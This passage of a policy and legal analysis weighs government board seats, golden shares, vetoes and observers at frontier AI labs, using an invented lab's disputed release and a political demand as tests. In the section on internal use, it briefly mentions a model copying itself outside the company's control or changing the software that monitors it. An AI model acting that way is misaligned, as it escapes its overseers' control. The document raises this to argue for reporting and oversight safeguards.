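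A lab is usually better placed to sue than its users. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge officials' pressure on social media companies because they could not show that particular officials had caused the restrictions on their posts. Users of an AI model could face the same difficulty if a lab quietly changed the model to get government approval, because they might never learn why it changed.

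### Whether the appointee is a federal officer

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate federal officers and the Senate to confirm them. For less senior officers, Congress can give the appointment to the president alone, a court or the head of a department. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied a test under which an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. It found that the administrative judges who heard cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers. Because the commission's staff had appointed them, which the clause does not allow, Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, was entitled to a new hearing before a different judge.

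A single government director at a lab is probably not an officer of the United States, because the company's charter creates the seat and the director votes on private business. If government directors held a majority and used the lab to exercise federal power, as Amtrak's board did when it helped write the punctuality standards, they would need to be properly appointed as officers. The Supreme Court left open whether Amtrak's president, chosen by the other directors, had been validly appointed. When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit in 2016, the court found the law invalid for other reasons, including Amtrak's financial interest in the rules it helped write for other railways. A law that let a lab with government directors help write rules for its competitors would face the same objection.

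A person who exercises a government veto has more authority than an ordinary director, especially under a statute that covers every lab. If that person was an officer of the United States but had not been properly appointed, the lab could ask a court to set aside the veto. US Steel's arrangement seems fairly safe from this challenge because William Kimmitt, who exercises the vetoes for Trump, holds a post that requires Senate confirmation.

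### Officials with two loyalties

Section 208 of title 18 forbids executive branch employees to take part in a government matter that affects their own financial interests or those of any organisation they serve as a director. A Commerce Department lawyer who joined a lab's board could not help decide that lab's export licence, or work on a rule aimed at the few companies that build frontier models. An official who breaks this law can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the violation was wilful.

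The statute can also prevent an official from taking the seat. In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that officials generally could not serve on the boards of outside organisations as part of their government work, because directors owe the organisation a duty of loyalty. The Office of Government Ethics made an exception for nonprofits in 2013, but not for companies. An official might therefore be able to join the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a nonprofit, but would need some other permission to join the board of OpenAI Group, which is a company.

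That permission could come from a statute authorising the service. The person who appointed the official could also grant a written waiver in advance, after finding that the conflict was too small to affect the official's work. That would be hard to conclude about someone whose government job was to oversee the same company. Under the 1996 opinion, an organisation could also release an official from fiduciary duties where state law permits, but Delaware law probably doesn't permit a full release.

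It is unclear how the government cleared David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to sit on US Steel's board. Trump's letter appointing him does not mention conflicts of interest, and the government does not seem to have published a waiver. It may have granted one privately, or its lawyers may think the CFIUS statute authorises his service. A journalist or union could ask for a copy of any waiver, which Section 208 requires the agency to provide. Without a waiver or statutory authority, Shapiro should stay out of Commerce's decisions on steel tariffs, which directly affect US Steel's profits.

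Section 208 does not apply to the president. Trump's letter describes him as the holder of US Steel's golden share, and he could use the veto himself without violating it, even if he owned stock in a competitor. The statute also does not cover private citizens who are not federal employees, so it did not apply to the Treasury's bank directors.

### Compensation for a forced seat or veto

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A lab that agreed to a government board seat or veto would rarely have a claim to compensation. If Congress imposed either without the lab's consent, a court would probably apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and consider the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the restriction. A director whom the rest of the board can outvote costs stockholders very little.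 A veto that kept a $10 billion product off the market for a year would give them a stronger case, though courts rarely award compensation for safety rules.

Courts are stricter when a law gives outsiders access to private premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers enter farms without the owners' consent. The Court added that safety inspections required in return for a licence or another benefit would generally not be takings. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of having to compensate labs for the presence of resident inspectors by making inspection a condition of a licence for frontier models.

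An investor's claim would also depend on how secure its rights were. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court found that a company's court-ordered hold on Iranian assets was too uncertain to support a claim for compensation, because the government could revoke the licence behind it at any time. The D.C. Circuit distinguished that case in *Ralls* because Ralls already owned its wind farms. Existing stockholders in a lab are closer to Ralls, while a foreign investor who still needs approval to complete a purchase has a weaker claim.

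Companies that object should go to court quickly. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court noted that owners might not get compensation for property that officials took without authority, and it decided the case before the damage grew.

AIG's stockholders had a similar difficulty after the 2008 rescue, when the government took almost 80% of the insurer in return for a loan. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares but awarded no damages, because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. An appeals court threw out the claim two years later because only AIG could sue over the shares, and its board had decided not to. A lab's stockholders could face the same obstacle if its directors had approved a deal with the government.

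### Lawsuits against the government and its director

Congress has waived the federal government's immunity from some lawsuits. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an agency's unlawful decision but does not provide damages. The Tucker Act lets a company claim money for a taking of its property or a broken contract, but the court that hears large claims generally cannot order the government to change its decision.

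The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president, because he is not an "agency" under the Act. US Steel might therefore find it harder to challenge a veto by Trump personally than the same veto by the Commerce Department. An official cannot solve this by promising in a contract that the company may sue, because only Congress can waive the government's immunity from lawsuits.

A director who is a federal employee may have more protection than other directors. If a stockholder sued over a vote, the Justice Department could certify that voting on the board was part of the director's government job. If the court agreed, the United States, which is immune from many such claims, would replace the director as defendant. Officials also have personal immunity from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. An appeals court dismissed the claim against Vullo on that ground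 in 2025, despite the Supreme Court's ruling the year before. A director from outside government would have to rely on the company's insurance and any indemnity it had agreed to pay.

### Public access to records

The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and companies the government controls. It applies to Amtrak in any year it receives a federal subsidy. A lab would not come under the Act because the government appointed one director or held a veto share, but it might if the government appointed a majority of the board.

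The Freedom of Information Act can cover documents that a government-appointed director shares with an agency, but only if the agency has obtained them. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data belonging to a private group was not an agency record merely because the government had paid for the research and could have asked for the data. A lab could therefore let officials read its most sensitive test results on its own premises without giving them copies. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder for anyone to check later whether officials had ignored a warning.

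The CFIUS statute has separate secrecy rules for material that companies submit to the committee, which is why US Steel's security agreement is not public.

### Changes that would most reduce the legal risk

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by passing a statute for the specific arrangement. The statute could define which decisions need government consent, on what grounds consent can be refused and which court hears appeals. It could also authorise an official to serve on the board and let the lab sue. Without such a statute, the government should at least tie each right to an existing statute and to the risk that statute covers.

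The government should also give the board seat and the veto to different people. A private citizen with relevant expertise could serve as the director, which would avoid section 208, and limiting the government to one seat would leave control with the lab's owners. A Senate-confirmed agency official could hold the veto, so that a lab could challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act.

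The agreement should also bar the government from using either right to influence the opinions a model expresses, and require written reasons for every refusal. An official could still privately threaten to delay a release over a model's political answers. But to carry out the threat, the official would have to give a different reason in writing, and the lab could show a court that the safety tests did not support it.

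## Two tests of a design: a disputed model release and a political demand

A lawful governance right can fail because it is too weak to stop a dangerous release, or because it is strong enough for an administration to use for political ends. The lab in the following example is invented, as are its model, rules and profits, but the governance rights resemble real ones.

The lab is an American public benefit corporation with seven directors and no foreign investors. Its chief executive can release a model without asking the board. Its newest model is very good at breaking into computer systems, and the head of testing wants three more weeks to find out whether customers can get around its safeguards. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the chief executive decides to release the model at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

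The lab could have any of these five designs:

- **One government director.** A government-appointed director holds one of the seven seats.
- **Three outside directors.** Private citizens whom the company nominates and the government approves hold three of the seven seats.
- **Golden share.** An agency must consent to the release of any model above a listed level of risk, and has 15 working days to answer.
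- **Observer with a right to delay.** A government employee attends board meetings, receives direct notice of high-risk releases, and can postpone each one once, for up to 30 days.
- **Safety committee.** Three people chosen by the company can halt a release by majority vote.

### Counting the votes

If all seven directors attend, a decision takes four votes. A single government director who wants to make the chief executive wait therefore needs the support of three others, while a group of three outside directors who agree needs one more vote.

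The charter could instead require the board to approve every high-risk release, and could require more than a simple majority. If approval takes *q* of *n* votes, *n* − *q* + 1 directors can block a release.

| Votes needed to approve a release | Votes that block it | Allies one government director needs | Allies three outside directors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
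| 6 of 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each of the other directors independently has a 30% chance of favouring delay. Under a simple majority, the government director has a 26% chance of finding at least three allies among six colleagues, while the three outside directors have a 76% chance of finding at least one among four. If approval takes six of the seven votes, the lone government director's chance of blocking a release rises to 88%. Real directors influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the voting threshold can matter more than the number of seats. The six-vote threshold also lets any two other directors block a release, including two who only want to remove the chief executive.

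Under Delaware's default rules, four of the seven directors are enough for a meeting and a majority of those present decides, so three votes could settle the matter. A charter meant to require six votes should therefore specify six of all seven directors, however many attend.

Ties are harder to anticipate. If one seat is vacant and the other six directors split evenly, the motion fails. The release then goes ahead if the motion was to stop it, but not if the motion was to approve it.

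Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for equal public representation on company boards would not always let public directors stop a release. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he says that when billionaires want to do something harmful, the public's representatives will say "sorry, you can't do that". On an eight-member board, four public directors could block anything that needed the board's approval, because a tied vote fails. They could not stop a release that the chief executive was free to make alone, because their motion to stop it would also tie.

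However, his bill would make allies easier to find. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, the bill would protect public directors, and other directors who agreed with them, from liability for putting the fund's public goals ahead of the company's finances. The Forum worries that some of the other directors would go along with the government out of fear of retaliation.

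### A release in 72 hours

The table applies the lab's ordinary rules, under which the chief executive decides and four votes can overrule that decision.

| Design | Does the government learn in time? | Does the matter reach the board? | Votes needed to stop the release | Can the right block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government director | Only if someone tells the director | Only if a second director helps to call a meeting | Four, so three allies | Rarely |
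| Three outside directors | Perhaps not, even if the directors do | Yes, once two of them know | Four, so one ally | Quite possibly |
| Golden share | Yes, if the lab classes the model as high-risk | It doesn't need to | None | Yes |
| Observer with a right to delay | Yes, on the same condition | It doesn't need to | None | For 30 days |
| Safety committee | Perhaps not | It doesn't need to | Two of the committee's three | Yes, if the committee wants to |

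The government director has very little time. Suppose the lab's bylaws let any two directors call a meeting with 24 hours' notice. For the board to meet before the release at 9 a.m. on Thursday, they must call the meeting by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. If a worried engineer phones the director at 5 p.m. on Tuesday and a second director agrees within the hour, the board can meet at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, 15 hours before the release. The board would then have one evening to understand a technical dispute that the lab's own specialists had not resolved.

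Three outside directors could call the meeting themselves and would need to persuade only one other person. But they are private citizens who must keep the company's information confidential, so the government might hear nothing until the model was public.

With a golden share, three days' notice would break the 15-day rule, and releasing the model would breach the charter even if the agency had not yet replied. The two sides would probably argue instead about whether the model needed consent at all. If the lab's tests put it just below the threshold, management would send no notice, and the agency might not learn of the model until its public release on Thursday.

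The observer's right depends on the same threshold. If it applies, the 30 days are longer than the three weeks the head of testing wants. The lab can release the model on day 31 unless management has changed its mind because of the results or the government has found another legal power. The 30 days should start only when the lab has handed over its full test results. Otherwise, management could send a vague notice early and let the time run out.

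The safety committee may be the quickest to act, because its members already know the staff and the tests. But the government cannot make it act. If two of its three members trust the chief executive's judgment, the company releases the model.

Officials could still turn to an export control, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable had been available for three days when the government ordered it offline and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues in *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials feared Chinese and Russian intelligence services might get the models and that someone might use them for cyberattacks. An emergency order is much faster than a board meeting, but this one came after customers already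 had access to the model.

### Using the model before any release

Suppose that six weeks earlier, the lab's engineers had let the same model write and run code on the company's own servers. No customer had access, so this was not a release, and neither the golden share nor the observer's right to delay applied. Management treated the change as routine engineering and did not mention it to the board. A safety committee with powers over development, like OpenAI's, could have intervened, but only if someone had told it about the change.

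Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains why this stage matters. Spies could steal the weights of a model in internal use, employees could misuse it, or the model could copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Her paper is about a project run by the US government, but its reporting rules could also work at a private lab. Technical teams would report:

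- at regular intervals, such as every quarter;
- each time "effective compute" grows by a set factor;
- whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore produce six, three and two reports respectively. She would also set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders hear of a danger before it becomes urgent.

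For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An engineer at the invented lab could use a similar channel to alert the observer on Monday morning, instead of phoning a director on Tuesday and possibly getting no answer.

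Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of their permissions. A narrower rule for a private lab would let the observer also delay a few dangerous permissions, such as letting a model change the software that monitors it.

### A political demand

A year later, the lab's chief executive criticises the administration's AI policy on television. A White House aide also dislikes the model's answers about immigration and has a friend at a competing lab. The aide asks the government's representative to get the answers changed, delay the next model until the competitor launches its own, or make the chief executive keep quiet.

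| Design | Who could refuse? | Who would know? | What could a court do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government director | The director, management and the other six directors | The board, if the director raises it there | Stop officials from threatening the lab |
| Three outside directors | The outside directors and management | Perhaps only the person the aide called | Stop officials from threatening the lab |
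| Golden share | The official with the veto, or management at the cost of a blocked model | Perhaps only that official and the chief executive | Set aside the refusal, if the law allows review |
| Observer with a right to delay | The observer, or management at the cost of 30 days | Perhaps only the observer and the chief executive | End the delay early, if it acts within 30 days |
| Safety committee | Management | Perhaps only management | Stop officials from threatening the lab |

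The government director is now the least dangerous appointee, because six colleagues can ignore the request. The director could still pass the lab's launch date to the competitor. The risk would be greater if the government had directors at several labs. American Action Forum notes that section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Different directors taking instructions from the same office could coordinate competitors much as a shared director could.

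Outside directors can refuse the aide without losing their seats if they can be removed only for good cause. Some might cooperate anyway because they hope for other directorships that require government approval.

The golden share, which worked so well against the dangerous release, gives the administration the most power when it makes a political demand. The official can block a model by saying that the safety tests are inconclusive, without mentioning politics. If the blocked model would earn $20 million a day, management might well decide that changing a few answers is cheaper than going to court.

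The safety committee gives the aide no leverage over the lab, but it is also little help if management wants to please the administration. A political slant is not usually a safety matter, so the committee might have no authority over it. The lab could protect itself better by requiring management to report every such request to the full board in writing.

#### How long a court takes

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of the cost of suing. The company filed its California case on 9 March 2026 and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In the meantime, more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's measures. If the invented lab got an injunction just as quickly, it would lose 17 days of sales, or $340 million.

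A lab could also wait much longer. In its other case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for emergency relief on 11 March, failed to get it, and lost on 25 September, 198 days after asking. At $20 million a day, the same wait would cost the invented lab almost $4 billion. The observer could cost it at most $600 million per model, which is still a serious threat but one the lab can plan for.

#### What the written record revealed

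In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. Michael complained in it that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which helped Judge Rita Lin conclude that officials were punishing the company for its speech. The day after the formal designation, Michael also emailed Anthropic to say "we are very close here" about a new contract, which makes it hard to believe that he thought the company was a saboteur.

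The D.C. Circuit gave the government much more latitude. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the court's view that assessments of national security call for "more deference". CCIA worries that the court's broad definition of supply chain risk could cover openly agreed licence terms. It has an interest in protecting contractors, but the concern seems fair.

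The wording of the permitted reasons for a veto is therefore crucial. If an official may refuse consent whenever a release "could affect national security", the lab will struggle to prove abuse. If the official must instead name a dangerous capability and the test that found it, a judge can check the refusal against the evidence. The veto clause should also state that public criticism of the government is never a ground for refusal.

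### The case for public votes and the alternatives

Supporters of public voting rights think existing regulation is too slow for decisions like the one on Thursday. Matt Bruenig, writing for the People's Policy Project (2026), argues that ownership gives the government "more fine-tuned control" and lets it act without waiting years for a statute or a new rule. His examples are Granite City and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that Trump stopped from outsourcing some technology jobs. He is right about speed when the public's votes cover the decision, but at the invented lab even half the board could not stop a release that never came to a vote.

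Bruenig is not very worried about misuse. He points out that Trump has put pressure on CBS, a private broadcaster, and shut down Fable, though the government owns no share in either company, and has done little with the businesses it does own. This is a good reply to the claim that private ownership protects a company from political pressure, but it is less reassuring about a veto over models. Unlike a power company, an AI model answers voters' questions about immigration, and officials who hold a veto do not need another legal excuse to delay a product.

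David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, fears that kind of control over information. In Fortune (2026), he warns that AI could "enforce ideological conformity" and that government ownership would make this more likely. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues more broadly against both small equity stakes and full nationalisation, because they replace competition with political decisions about which companies and uses deserve support. He would rely on broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

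General rules would work well against the aide's demand, because nobody would have a special right over one lab. They would work on Thursday only if Congress had already acted. A law could require every lab to finish certain tests before releasing a model, but if those tests did not cover the danger that worried the head of testing, the government would have to rely on persuasion or an emergency order.

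A government that owns ordinary shares may also be reluctant to stop a profitable release. Sanders and Schneier (2026) raise this objection in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, arguing that Norway's dependence on oil companies has discouraged it from pushing them to act on climate change. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, use Norway to argue the opposite, because its government has told its wealth fund to press more than 7,000 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

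Both could be right, since a fund can press for change across thousands of companies while its government protects the industry that made it rich. A fund holding half of a few AI labs would be closer to the government's position. If it owned half of the hypothetical lab, a 30-day delay would cost it $300 million. A golden share with no claim on profits avoids this conflict of interest.

Sanders and Schneier would tax the labs rather than buy into them, and would build a public AI model to compete with them, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. Users could then switch to the public model if a private lab slanted its answers. But the public model would need its own protection from politicians, and it would not stop a competitor's dangerous release. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) goes further and suggests turning the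 two labs into public agencies if they fail financially. The government could then stop a release by ordering its own agency to wait, but the White House aide might also find it easier to get the answers changed.

The opposite approach is to let the public share the profits while keeping officials out of decisions. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would put any public stake in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights. The fund would either have no board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial mandate, and the government would get no special power over what models say. The aide's demand would fail under this design. But the design would not stop Thursday's release either, and a director with a purely financial mandate might vote for it. Kalash would leave safety to general laws, a position close to Thierer's, though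 the two disagree about public stakes.

### Safeguards against both failures

The aide could abuse any right strong enough to stop the release in 72 hours, so the design has to limit abuse without making the right useless.

**A narrow list of powers**, like the reserved matters suggested earlier for a golden share, probably helps most. It leaves gaps, such as internal use, but an annual review would help to close them, provided that neither the lab nor the agency could change the list alone.

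**Involving more than one body in appointments** makes it harder for a president to install loyalists. Senator Bernie Sanders's office says his bill would make the president choose the fund's commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. This safeguard is weaker when one party controls both the White House and Congress. Wilkins and Tucker accept that an administration might use the government's shareholder votes to enrich the president's family, and they also want Congress to supervise how the government votes its shares.

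Another option is to require two officials to agree before the government can block a release. Suppose each would object to a dangerous release 90% of the time and give in to a political demand 10% of the time. If they decide independently, requiring both reduces the share of political demands that succeed from 10% to 1%, but it also reduces the share of dangerous releases they stop from 90% to 81%. A compromise would let one official impose a short delay and require both for anything longer. But if both owe their jobs to the same president, they may give in together, and requiring the second official would add little protection against political demands.

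Fixed terms protect an appointee who refuses the aide, but only if dismissal is also restricted, because a government that elects a director through its own share can normally remove that director at any time. The government could promise the lab in a contract not to remove the director without good cause. A long term also protects an appointee who is lazy or out of date, so three years might be better than ten.

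**Separation from procurement and regulation** keeps an official from trading consent to a release for a cheaper government contract. PBS noted in a report on the Fable order that the government was already Anthropic's customer and might become its shareholder. Kalash would keep public shares away from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI.

But putting these jobs in different agencies may not be enough. After Trump told the government to stop using Anthropic's products, eight agencies besides the Pentagon issued orders to comply, most within hours, according to the California court. One was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up to be independent. The official with the veto would need legal protection from the president's instructions, and it is doubtful how much protection the Constitution allows.

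**Written reasons** take little time to write, even in a real emergency. An agency that has seen the test results can explain its concern in a page and add the evidence within a few days. The reasons should go to the lab's whole board and to a congressional committee, with secret details removed where necessary. If only the chief executive sees them, the two sides can still settle the matter quietly by changing the model's answers.

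Each delay should have an expiry date, as should the right to impose one. An open-ended refusal lets officials wait until the lab gives in. Ending each delay automatically after 30 days forces them to find evidence in that time, though it may allow the release of a model whose risks are real but take longer to investigate.

Court review works better if the government has to start the case. With an ordinary veto, the lab must sue while its product stays off the market. The charter could instead let the lab release the model after 30 days unless a judge extended the delay before then. The government would need a statute to guarantee such a fast hearing. Even then, the judge might accept the agency's view of national security too readily.

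With these safeguards, the observer's right to delay seems the best compromise among the five designs. It would delay the risky model long enough for the head of testing to finish, and would give the aide only a limited threat to use. It works best alongside a company safety committee that can extend the delay after the government's time limit. A government that expected a single release to cause a catastrophe might reasonably want a golden share despite the greater risk of abuse.

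### Checklist for a real proposal

1. **Decision.** Which decision does the right cover, and who makes that decision today? A board vote is of little use if the chief executive decides alone.
2. **Notice.** Who must tell the government, how early, and with which test results? A 72-hour warning should not satisfy the rule.
3. **Threshold.** Can the lab avoid the right by grading its own model just below the limit?
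4. **Internal use.** Does anyone outside management learn when a dangerous model starts work inside the company?
5. **Votes.** How many allies does the appointee need if every director attends, if three are absent, and if the vote is tied?
6. **Default.** If nobody answers in time, does the release go ahead or wait?
7. **Scope.** Can the holder only delay or refuse, or also give orders? Does the text exclude political opinions, prices and the choice of customers?
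8. **Independence.** Who appoints and dismisses the holder, and does that person also buy from the lab, regulate it or own shares in a competitor?
9. **Reasons.** Must the holder put a refusal in writing, and will anyone besides the chief executive read it?
10. **Cost of resisting.** How much would the lab lose before a court could rule, and which side has to sue?
11. **Expiry.** When does each delay end, and when does the whole arrangement end unless someone renews it?
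12. **A change of government.** Would the proposal's supporters still want it if their political opponents held the right?
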